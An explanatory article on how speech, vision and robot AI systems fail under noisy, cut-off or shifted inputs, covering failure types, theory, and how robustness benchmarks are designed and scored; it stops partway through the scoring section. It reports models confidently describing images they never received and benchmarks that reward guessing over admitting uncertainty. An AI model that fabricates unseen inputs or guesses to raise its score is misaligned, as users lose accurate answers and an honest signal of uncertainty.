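# How AI systems fail under degraded, noisy or partial inputs

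## What counts as a degraded, noisy or partial input

Degraded, noisy and partial inputs are recordings, images and messages that reach an AI system in worse condition than the data its developers trained and tested it on. Examples include speech with an echo, an image taken through a greasy lens, and a message containing only half a sentence. Robustness is how well a system maintains its clean-input performance on such inputs.

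*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, which turn recorded speech into text. Their average error rate was 5.7% on clean recordings of sentences read aloud in four languages. The paper's own test set, WildASR, contains real human speech that was distorted, cut short or chosen from speakers and situations that ordinary test sets cover thinly. On some parts of WildASR, errors outnumbered the characters in the correct transcript. People who transcribed samples from WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7%, so the speech was still mostly intelligible to people.

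### Distorted, missing and shifted inputs

Suppose a person asks a kitchen speaker to set a timer. If noise from an extractor fan distorts the signal but all the words are there, the input is degraded. If the software cuts off the recording halfway through the sentence and the number of minutes is missing, the input is partial, even if the rest is clear. If the person is four years old, the system can still get a clean and complete recording wrong because its training data included few four-year-olds. Researchers call this last problem domain shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

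Partial inputs are the hardest of these to spot. A user who describes a rash to a chatbot but leaves out their fever has sent a partial input, even if every word is spelled correctly, and nothing in the message shows that a symptom is missing.

These categories overlap. An old telephone channel that carries 8,000 samples a second distorts a voice, but it also discards every frequency above 4,000 hertz, so some information is lost. A blurred photograph is also a shifted input if the training set held few blurred photographs. The categories are still useful because they need different remedies. Engineers can clean a distorted signal or train a model on signals with the same distortion. If a model handles small children's speech poorly, training it on recordings of more small children helps. Neither approach can supply the missing number of minutes. A better model would only make a more plausible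 guess, so the system has to ask.

People can also damage an input on purpose. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual distinction between natural and adversarial perturbations. A natural perturbation is a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. An adversarial perturbation adds a change $\delta$ to an input $X$, giving $X + \delta$, while the right answer stays the same. This notation leaves out how the change came about, which is arguably what matters most. An attacker searches for the $\delta$ that does the most harm, whereas noise from a poor microphone is not chosen to cause errors. The two categories are easy to confuse, and the paper itself discusses spelling and grammar mistakes under adversarial robustness, alongside attack prompts. The subject here is natural degradation, and an attack's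 success rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user on a bad line gets a wrong result.

### Where the trouble comes from

The environment, the hardware or the user can damage an input. Where the damage comes from is separate from whether the input is distorted, missing or shifted. For example, a sentence can break off because a door slammed, the network dropped or the speaker forgot what they were saying.

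For voice assistants, much of the environmental degradation comes from room acoustics. Tay and colleagues simulated echo by varying how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels (0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds). They simulated distance by placing the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the speaker, where reflections overwhelm the direct sound and short consonants become hard to make out. Robots have trouble with fog and changes in lighting. *StableVLA* (2026) reports tests with increasingly severe fog in a robot's camera images, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a suite of disturbances for robot controllers, changes the shadows and the strength, direction and colour of the light.

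Hardware also introduces faults. A microphone clips when a sound is too loud for it, which flattens the peaks of the waveform. A telephone codec (the scheme that compresses a call) narrows the voice's frequency range before the assistant receives it. For robots, *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) lists electronic noise, dead pixels and contaminants on the lens as faults that corrupt the image before a model interprets it. Someone can also knock the camera, so that a familiar table appears from an unfamiliar angle.

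Users are another source of difficult inputs. An assistant may receive speech from a child, whose voice is higher and whose rhythm is less regular than an adult's, or a typed question full of spelling mistakes. A robot may get an instruction worded more elaborately than its training examples, which is one of the disturbances in *LIBERO-Plus*, or an instruction in another language, which *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) examines. None of this is the user's fault. If a system struggles with a child's ordinary speech, the gap is in its training data.

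### How the systems turn input into output

A voice assistant's microphone converts air pressure into a stream of numbers. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes three designs for handling that stream. In a chained pipeline, one component turns speech into text, a language model reads the text and decides what to do (answer, look something up, book an appointment), and another component speaks the reply. In the second design, a single model takes in the audio directly and answers in speech. In GPT-Live, a newer arrangement, one model listens and talks at the same time while a separate backend does the reasoning and uses the tools.

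Degradation can enter a chained voice pipeline at nearly every stage: in the room, at the microphone, on the network, or in the software that decides when the user has finished talking. It usually turns into wrong words in the speech recogniser. The language model then receives only text, and a plain transcript doesn't show which words came from noisy audio.

Direct audio models don't have to commit to a transcript, but they may not avoid this problem, because some seem to form one internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three direct models, answer by answer, with chained systems that paired a speech recogniser with the same language model used inside each direct model. One direct model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its chained counterpart. When both picked the wrong topic for a news item, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The study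 also found the literal transcript forming in the direct models' intermediate computations. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed with its counterpart much less, so the close match doesn't hold for all direct models, and the systems tested are no longer recent. Under background chatter, the direct models generally lost more accuracy than the chained ones.

An image-reading model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In a common design, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a visual token. The projector converts these tokens into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model reads them together with the user's question.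 A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares, whether it is sharp or smeared. Blur and glare change the values in the tokens, but the language model still gets a full set and answers from it.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes a step further and moves a machine. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define it as a system that takes visual observations and a natural-language instruction and directly generates control commands. A model that merely selects from a menu of ready-made skills does not qualify. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the controller as

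$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t].$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's input at time $t$, which consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's readings of its own position $q_t$. The output $A_t$ is usually a chunk of several future movements.

The effect of bad input depends on which of these it comes through. The instruction normally stays the same for the whole task, so a garbled one can mislead the robot from start to finish. Images change at every step, so a good frame may soon follow a bad one. But Kadam and Parsa report that most VLAs look only at the current moment, so they cannot fall back on a clear view from a second earlier. Chunking reduces the build-up of small errors from step to step, but it also means that the robot may carry out several movements based on one blurred image.

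Errors can even enter after the model has produced its output. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that small deviations in a robot's movements, such as those caused by motor calibration errors or actuator delays, led to large failures later in the task. Strictly, these are output faults, but they affect the next input because the camera then shows the arm in the wrong place.

### Word error rate

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). The scorer lines up the transcript with the words the person actually said, in whichever way needs the fewest corrections, and computes

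$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of deleted words, $I$ the number of inserted words and $N$ the number of words spoken. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Tay and colleagues count characters instead.

Suppose a person says "turn off the stove" and the transcript reads "turn on the stove". The substitution reverses the meaning, but it is the only error in four spoken words, so the word error rate (WER) is 1/4, or 25%.

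If the person says "stop" and the transcript reads "stop by the store", the recogniser got the only spoken word right but added three, so the WER is (0 + 0 + 3)/1, or 300%. WER can exceed 100% because $N$ counts only the words the person said, and nothing limits how many a system can add. With the same formula applied to characters instead of words, Qwen2-Audio scored 224.4% on Japanese recordings that Tay and colleagues had cut off mid-sentence or mid-word.

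The stove-and-store transcript with the far better score is probably the more dangerous of the two. Given the other one, "stop by the store", an assistant may well ask which store, which would alert the user to the error. WER weights every word equally, so losing "please" counts as much as losing "not". Other robustness measures try to capture changes of meaning or worst cases, but WER is still the standard measure, and a low average does not guarantee that a system will handle a particular command correctly.

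### Four kinds of failure

The harm a bad input does depends a good deal on whether anyone notices, and a visible error is the mildest case. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which the background noise was only 5 decibels quieter than the speech. A recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the language model behind it then chose the wrong object and the wrong action. If the assistant shows its transcript on a screen, the user can see the mistake and try again.

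A silent wrong answer gives no such cue, so someone who does not already know the answer cannot tell that it is wrong. *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken factual questions in Telugu, includes a question about ringworm in which the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word of similar sound. The language model had answered "fungus" from the correct text but answered "heat" from the faulty transcript. Across the whole test, 11.9% of questions got worse answers from the recogniser's transcripts than from correct text, and 4.8% got better ones, so many transcription errors did no harm and some happened to help. Direct audio models also make silent errors, and they may leave no transcript to check. The same study that recorded "Feet down" found one that interpreted a request correctly except that it put "rock" where the user had said "rap".

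Sometimes a system invents input it did not receive, which is a form of hallucination (fluent output that the input does not support). A speech recogniser that gets half a sentence may add a likely second half, which is serious if the user said "delete" and the transcript says "delete all". Image models can describe an image they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about pictures that were left out of the prompt. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. In medical questions, the invented findings leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a skin photo that failed to upload could lead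 to a cancer diagnosis.

The questions in that experiment all assumed that a picture was there, which probably raises the rates. An application can check that a file has arrived before it calls the model, but that check can't detect when part of the object in the picture is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part from pictures of familiar objects, and the ten models it tested tended to report the part as present. One model cropped an image to look more closely, and the crop plainly showed an aircraft without its horizontal stabiliser, but the model attributed the absence to the cropping.

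The remaining failure is a refusal or a stall, in which the assistant says it did not understand or says nothing, or the robot stops. OpenAI tells developers to test for unwanted silence, dropped audio and timeouts. Refusing or stalling is a failure only when the input was good enough to act on. If the photo never arrived, "I can't see an image" is the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly allow "NotKnown" as a valid output for inputs far from the training data. Abstention means declining to answer or act, or asking for clarification, because the input is not good enough. Too much abstention makes an assistant less useful, even if it is robust, because people don't want to repeat every second sentence.

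Evidence on how often these failures occur and whom they affect comes from theory, from experiments that damage clean speech, text and images by known amounts, and from comparisons of error rates between age groups. Crash investigations and studies of people using assistants cover what happens outside the laboratory, and trials of remedies cover how much of the damage engineers can undo.

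## What theory predicts about models given bad inputs

A system can fail on a bad input because the information it needs is gone, in which case no system could succeed. It can also fail because the information is still there but in a form it never learned to use, and more training helps only in this second case.

### Lost information and unused information

The data-processing inequality covers the case of lost information. Let $Y$ be what a speaker meant, $X$ the recording that reaches the assistant, and $Z$ a processed version of that recording, for example after noise removal. If $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, then

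$$I(X;Y) \ge I(Z;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can preserve information about what the speaker meant or lose it, but it can't add any. This is why no filter or larger model can recover the missing minutes in the timer example. Even a noise remover trained on thousands of hours of other people's speech has no further evidence about this request, whereas the user's answer to a question is new evidence.

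Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement about errors for a choice between two classes. An ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities and always picks the likelier class, never makes fewer errors on processed data than on raw data. Real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples, and for one such classifier they prove that suitable processing does help. It estimates the centre of each class from $N$ training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. With $d$ measurements per point, its error rate is approximately

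$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

where $S$ is the separation of the classes relative to the noise, and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. As $N$ grows, the error falls towards $Q(\sqrt S)$, a floor that no classifier can beat. Any error above the floor comes from having too little training data.

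With $d = 2000$, $S = 2.25$ and 100 training examples per class, the formula gives an error rate of 26%, while the lowest possible rate is 6.7%. Turgeman and Tirer's processing step can compress the 2,000 measurements to 1,000 without reducing the difference between the classes, which lowers the error rate to 20%. Although the step adds no information, it removes variation that the classifier would otherwise need many more examples to learn to ignore.

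Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with a neural network and noisy photographs. Running a denoiser first reduced errors, and the gain was largest at intermediate amounts of training data. In the simulated two-class problem, the gain was also larger when one class had fewer training examples than the other. This is only a hint that cleaning up the signal helps most with inputs that are rare in the training data. The noise in these experiments was the same in training and testing, and they expect a larger benefit under domain shift.

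Nobody can calculate the floor for real speech, because nobody knows the true probabilities, but human listeners provide a partial check. If people can transcribe a recording, it still contains enough information to identify the words, and a recogniser that gets them wrong has failed to use it. By this test, much of the models' error on WildASR was avoidable, since people could mostly transcribe the recordings. If people fail too, the test doesn't show whether the error was avoidable, because software might detect patterns that people can't hear.

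### Error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a model's error after a domain shift. Suppose that a model $h$, which sorts inputs into two classes, learned from adults' speech and now receives children's speech. In simplified notation, their bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{use}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda .$$

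The term $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$ is the model's error rate on fresh recordings of adults, which developers routinely measure.

The distance between the domains, $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, depends on how often models disagree with each other. Take any two models of the same type and compare how often they give different answers on adults' and on children's recordings. The distance is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

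$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2\sup_{h',h''}\Big|\Pr_{\text{train}}[h'(x)\neq h''(x)]-\Pr_{\text{use}}[h'(x)\neq h''(x)]\Big| .$$

If two models almost always agree on adults' recordings but disagree on 60% of children's, tests on adults cannot show which model to trust on children's recordings.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total any single model can achieve when its error rates on adults and children are added together. If the children's recordings have lost essential information, every model does badly on them and $\lambda$ is large. It is also large if the two groups use the same sounds to mean different things, because then no single model can do well on both.

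The proof compares $h$ with this best joint model. The error of $h$ on children is at most the joint model's error on children plus the rate at which the two models disagree on children. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on adults plus half the distance, and the models can disagree on an adult only when at least one of them is wrong.

The bound is usually too loose to predict an error rate, partly because the distance is a worst case over all pairs of models. Suppose a new microphone adds a faint hum to every recording. If some pair of models disagrees exactly when the hum is present, the distance reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound exceeds 100%, even for a model whose predictions the hum doesn't change.

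Estimating the distance from a finite sample makes matters worse. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain, the full bound has a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is, and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with linear models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. These had $v = 1601$, and there were at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. For $m = 5000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate can never exceed 1. They left the term out of their approximation and warned that their plotted values were not estimates of the true error.

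*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found that all of them were vacuous, meaning that they ruled out no error rate. Allowances for finite samples accounted for much of the looseness, and newer statistical methods tightened the bounds considerably. $\lambda$ is also hard to calculate because it requires labelled data from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough such data would not need to adapt a model from another domain.

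The bound is more useful for comparisons. In the review experiments, the team trained a classifier to tell two product types apart and used its success as a rough measure of the distance between them. Sentiment models trained on more distant product types made more errors on clothing reviews. In a numerical illustration based on similar values, once a developer had about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain, the bound was lowest when training ignored the old domain's data, however much there was. The figure is specific to those linear models, but the same reasoning suggests that a modest set of children's recordings can help more than a huge additional set of adult recordings.

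### When the prior fills the gap

Much hallucination on bad inputs makes sense as a prior taking over when the evidence is weak. A prior is the probability of each possibility before the system has heard anything. Suppose that users of a voice assistant say "delete all" 70% of the time and "delete this" 30% of the time. A user now says "delete this", and the clear audio favours "delete this" by 50 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

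$$\frac{P(\text{this}\mid\text{audio})}{P(\text{all}\mid\text{audio})}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 50\approx 21.4,$$

so the probability of "delete this" is 95.5%.

If the recording cuts off after "delete", the audio fits both phrases equally well, so the probability of "delete all" stays at 70%. A recogniser that outputs the most likely sentence therefore writes "delete all". The transcript is as fluent as one made from clear audio, but it contains a word that the microphone never picked up. Tay and colleagues measured errors of this kind on cut-off recordings.

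The prior can outweigh weak evidence even when that evidence favours the correct answer. If 70% of requests are "delete all" and the rest are "delete this", noisy audio that favours "delete this" by 2 to 1 still leaves "delete all" more likely, at 54%. The resulting errors also fall on users with less common requests. When the audio is uninformative, the recogniser always writes "delete all", which is right 70% of the time but wrong for every user who meant "delete this".

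This account is simplified, because modern speech recognisers don't necessarily calculate a prior and weigh the audio separately. But it explains why hallucinated text tends to be plausible, since the prior reflects what people commonly say.

Language models have a related problem with facts that their training data barely cover. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect a model's rate of false statements to how well it could tell valid statements from invalid ones. No general pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model can't recognise the right date unless it has seen it often enough. In their simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Their theory doesn't cover questions that depend on something the user left out, such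 as their example of someone who asks about phones but means landlines. For such partial inputs, the "delete all" calculation is the better guide.

### When to act and when to ask

A system with accurate probabilities for its possible answers can avoid many of these errors by asking instead of answering. Chow derived the best rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also describes the loss-based form of this rule, in which the system abstains whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining.

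Suppose that a wrong action costs 20 and a question costs 1, because it takes a little of the user's time. If the likeliest command has probability $p$, acting on it has an expected cost of $20(1-p)$. The system should therefore act only when

$$20(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.95 .$$

| Audio favours "delete this" by | Likeliest command | Probability | Expected cost of acting | Decision |
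|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 (clear) | "delete this" | 95.5% | 0.9 | Act |
| 10 to 1 | "delete this" | 81% | 3.8 | Ask |
| 2 to 1 | "delete all" | 54% | 9.2 | Ask |
| 1 to 1 (cut off) | "delete all" | 70% | 6.0 | Ask |

The threshold for acting without asking depends only on how bad a mistake would be and how bad it is to ask. Playing the wrong song might be twice as bad as asking, so the system should play a song when it is more than 50% sure that it is the right one. Asking as often as it does before deleting files would irritate users.

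Chow's rule works only if the model's probabilities are right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence are correct. A developer can check this on clean recordings, but the result may not hold for degraded ones. Suppose that almost all training recordings in which speech stopped after "delete" came from people who said "all" very quietly. If a network fault cuts off a recording at the same point, the model might wrongly treat the silence as favouring "delete all" by 10 to 1. This would raise its confidence from 70% to 96%, which is above the threshold, so it would delete everything without asking. The true probability would still be 70%, and the expected loss from acting would still be 6.

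Chow's rule tends to fail when users need it most, because an unfamiliar distortion can make both the answer and the confidence estimate wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This gave better results on satellite and aerial-type sensor data, but someone still has to choose the thresholds using examples that resemble the inputs in use. Recalibrating a model or training it to abstain also requires such examples.

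Some assistants may be poorly calibrated even on clean inputs. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual way of scoring language models teaches them to guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing is therefore the better choice as long as the guess has any chance of being right. The team examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

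They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer should lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0, \quad\text{that is, if } p>t .$$

This is Chow's rule expressed as exam scoring. At $t = 0.95$ the penalty is 19 points, which matches the deletion example. There, the loss is 0 for a correct action, 1 for a question and 20 for a wrong action. Subtracting each loss from the loss for asking gives scores of 1, 0 and −19.

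*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds evidence from real models. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. In another test, four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would reject the change.

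The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how much hallucination it explains is less certain, because that depends on how heavily developers select and train models for such scores. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when the 2025 paper appeared, so they had a good view of the process, but they did not measure this effect separately from other causes.

Word error rate (WER) creates a similar incentive in speech recognition. If a cough hides one spoken word, leaving a gap counts as one error (a deletion), and so does writing the wrong word (a substitution). A correct guess adds no error, so guessing a single word never scores worse than leaving the gap. WER does count words added where nobody spoke as errors.

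### Compounding errors in robots trained by imitation

An error in a transcript may lead to only one wrong action, but a robot's mistake also changes the situation it has to act in next. Many robots learn by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy what a human demonstrator did in each situation. Suppose such a robot makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations the demonstrations cover. A mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, for example with the gripper slightly to one side of the cup. The robot has no examples of how to recover from there, so in the worst case every later step is also wrong.

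In a task of $H$ steps, a first mistake at step $t$ then causes up to $H-t+1$ wrong steps. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the number of steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. If the robot could recover immediately after each mistake, the figures would be only 0.1 and 0.2. A smeared lens that triples $\varepsilon$ also triples the limit, to about 15 wrong steps out of 100.

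Ross and Bagnell proved this quadratic result in 2010. They also showed that no better general guarantee in terms of $\varepsilon$ is possible for behaviour cloning, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). One response, called DAgger, is to let the robot make mistakes and have an expert label the right action in the situations it reaches. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that even this cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. Worst cases may be uncommon, though, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists many practical studies in which DAgger and similar methods did better. It also notes that their advantage may have causes unrelated to the length of the task.

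Later theory improves on the quadratic result for tasks with a limited set of distinct actions. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) can remove the harmful dependence on task length.

Theory predicts worse errors for continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that would settle by itself after a small push. This happens because the imperfect controller responds to its own deviation and makes it larger. If a deviation of 1 millimetre grew by 5% at each step, it would reach about 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

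Exponential growth is not inevitable either, since the same paper finds that demonstrations with good coverage of possible situations prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* recommends collecting exploratory demonstrations and having the robot commit to several movements at a time. These remedies help a robot that has drifted off course, but they may do less for one with a dirty camera, because its images can look unlike any demonstration even when the arm is where it should be.

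### How large the failures are, and for whom

These results can't by themselves give the error rate of a particular assistant in a particular kitchen, because each formula contains a quantity that someone has to measure, such as the strength of the evidence in an echoing recording or a robot's error rate per step when its camera lens is greasy. The robot results are mostly limits on how badly a robot can do, and a real robot may do much better.

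Theory also can't predict how errors are distributed across groups of users without data about each group. Suppose that 95% of an assistant's users are adults, with an error rate of 5%, and 5% are children, with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 6.75%, only slightly higher than the rate for adults, so someone who saw only that figure would not know how often the assistant fails children. A researcher can treat children as a separate domain and apply the Ben-David bound to them, but calculating $\lambda$ would require transcribed recordings of children, which the researcher could use to measure the error rate directly.

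## How a robustness test is designed and scored

A robustness test compares a system's errors on clean and degraded versions of the same material, or on material from different groups of users. The result depends on which conditions the tester chose, how severe they were and how the tester counted errors.

### Conditions of use, distortions and severities

The tester starts by listing where, how and by whom people will use the system. For a kitchen speaker, the list might include an extractor fan, a speaker four metres away and a four-year-old. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness as average accuracy over such conditions:

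$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ a clean input and $y$ the right answer. The corruption $c$ is a defined distortion at a chosen severity, and each corruption is weighted by how often it occurs in use. These frequencies can greatly change the result. If a voice assistant gets 5% of requests wrong in a quiet kitchen and 30% wrong with the fan on, and the fan is on for a tenth of requests, the average error is 7.5%. A test in which half the recordings contain fan noise would give 17.5%. If nobody knows how often the fan runs, reporting the two conditions separately is better.

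Hendrycks and Dietterich's test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital processing, to a standard collection of photographs. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training a model on the corruptions used to test it, because earlier studies found that training on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds. A good score after such training may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles distortions it wasn't trained on.

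A test that uses many corruptions can count the same weakness twice. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a score to check for this. The tester trains two identical networks, each with a different corruption added to its training images, and measures how much training on one corruption improves robustness to the other. The score is 0 if there is no benefit and 1 if the corruptions are the same.

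Severities are most useful in physical units, such as the time an echo takes to fade, because an engineer can measure the same quantity in a real kitchen. A label like "severity 3" can't be matched to conditions outside the test. The range should also extend to the point where people begin to struggle. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), people's accuracy on corrupted images fell slowly at first and then much faster beyond a turning point.

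### One factor at a time, then combinations

Factor isolation means changing one condition while keeping everything else the same, especially the words or the picture. Tay and colleagues did this in WildASR by adding distortions to existing recordings, so the clean and degraded versions had the same speaker and transcript. In the distance test, they also kept the simulated room the same. Differences in sentence difficulty therefore don't affect the comparison.

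Robustness tests rarely isolate one kind of degradation perfectly. The telephone test in WildASR lowers the sampling rate and adds codec distortion, so it can't show which of the two caused an error. A further test that only lowers the sampling rate would separate the two effects. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even its "noise" images contain slight compression damage.

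The tester also has to keep the instruction given to the model constant. Tay and colleagues used ten different wordings to ask Gemini 2.5 Pro for a transcript. The error rates for the ten wordings had a standard deviation of 46.1 percentage points on Chinese children's speech, but at most 0.6 for the English groups. A tester who used one wording for children and another for adults could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of age.

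*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tests voice agents on simulated customer-service calls and varies accent, background noise, connection quality and the caller's behaviour independently. The paper criticises an earlier benchmark, τ-Voice, for changing the caller's persona together with the accent. If an agent does worse on such a call, the cause could be the accent or a persona trait such as impatience.

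Real users often face several problems at once, and the separate effects need not add up. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the increases in error from two distortions alone, and $\Delta_{AB}$ is the increase from both together, then

$$\text{interaction}=\Delta_{AB}-(\Delta_A+\Delta_B).$$

*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested models that take several kinds of input, such as sound and pictures, and compared the accuracy they lost under combined corruptions with the sum of the losses from each corruption alone. Across four types of combination, the combined loss was on average 0.94 to 22.62 percentage points smaller than the sum. For Gemini 3 Flash, none of the 29 combinations did more damage than its most harmful corruption did alone. This may be partly because accuracy can't fall below zero, so a model that starts at 90% can't lose 60 points twice.

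Word error rate (WER) has no upper limit. In WildASR, inserting noise into English conversations raised the average WER to 87.6%, whereas adding the separate effects of conversational speech and inserted noise would give about 22%. The conversations and the read sentences came from different collections, so they may differ in more than speaking style, but the gap between the two figures is too large to assume that the effects simply add.

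Testing every combination is impractical. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C form 105 pairs, and with five severities for each corruption, those pairs produce 2,625 conditions. It makes more sense to test combinations that occur in use, such as a small child speaking while a fan is on. WildASR does not test that combination, because Tay and colleagues removed noisy recordings from the children's set and added their distortions only to other recordings.

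### Measuring the drop from clean performance

Let $E_{\text{clean}}$ be the error rate on clean inputs and $E_c$ the error rate under corruption $c$. The absolute and relative drops in performance are

$$\Delta_{\text{abs}}=E_c-E_{\text{clean}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{rel}}=\frac{E_c-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Absolute and relative increases in error can rank two systems in opposite orders. If noise raises one recogniser's error from 2% to 6% and another's from 20% to 30%, the first has the smaller absolute increase (4 points against 10) but the larger relative increase (200% against 50%). Most users would prefer the first recogniser because it makes fewer errors in both conditions, but readers can't see this if a report gives only the increases.

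A net drop in accuracy can understate how many answers changed, because some changes cancel out. If a model gets 80 of 100 pictures right, and blur makes 15 of those answers wrong but corrects 5 others, accuracy falls by 10 points although 20 answers changed. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that as corruption became more severe, it did more damage to predictions that had been right, but also moved some wrong predictions towards the correct answer. That movement is probably instability rather than a real benefit, so it helps to report both kinds of change.

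ImageNet-C combines its 75 error rates into one number by comparing them with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For model $f$, with $E^f_{s,c}$ its error under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}^f_c .$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. ResNet-50, a later network, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. Its error on clean pictures was only 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so progress on clean pictures carried over only partly to corrupted ones. Its scores on individual corruptions ranged from 57% for changes in brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. The mean gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so snow counts as much as motion blur even for an indoor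 robot.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

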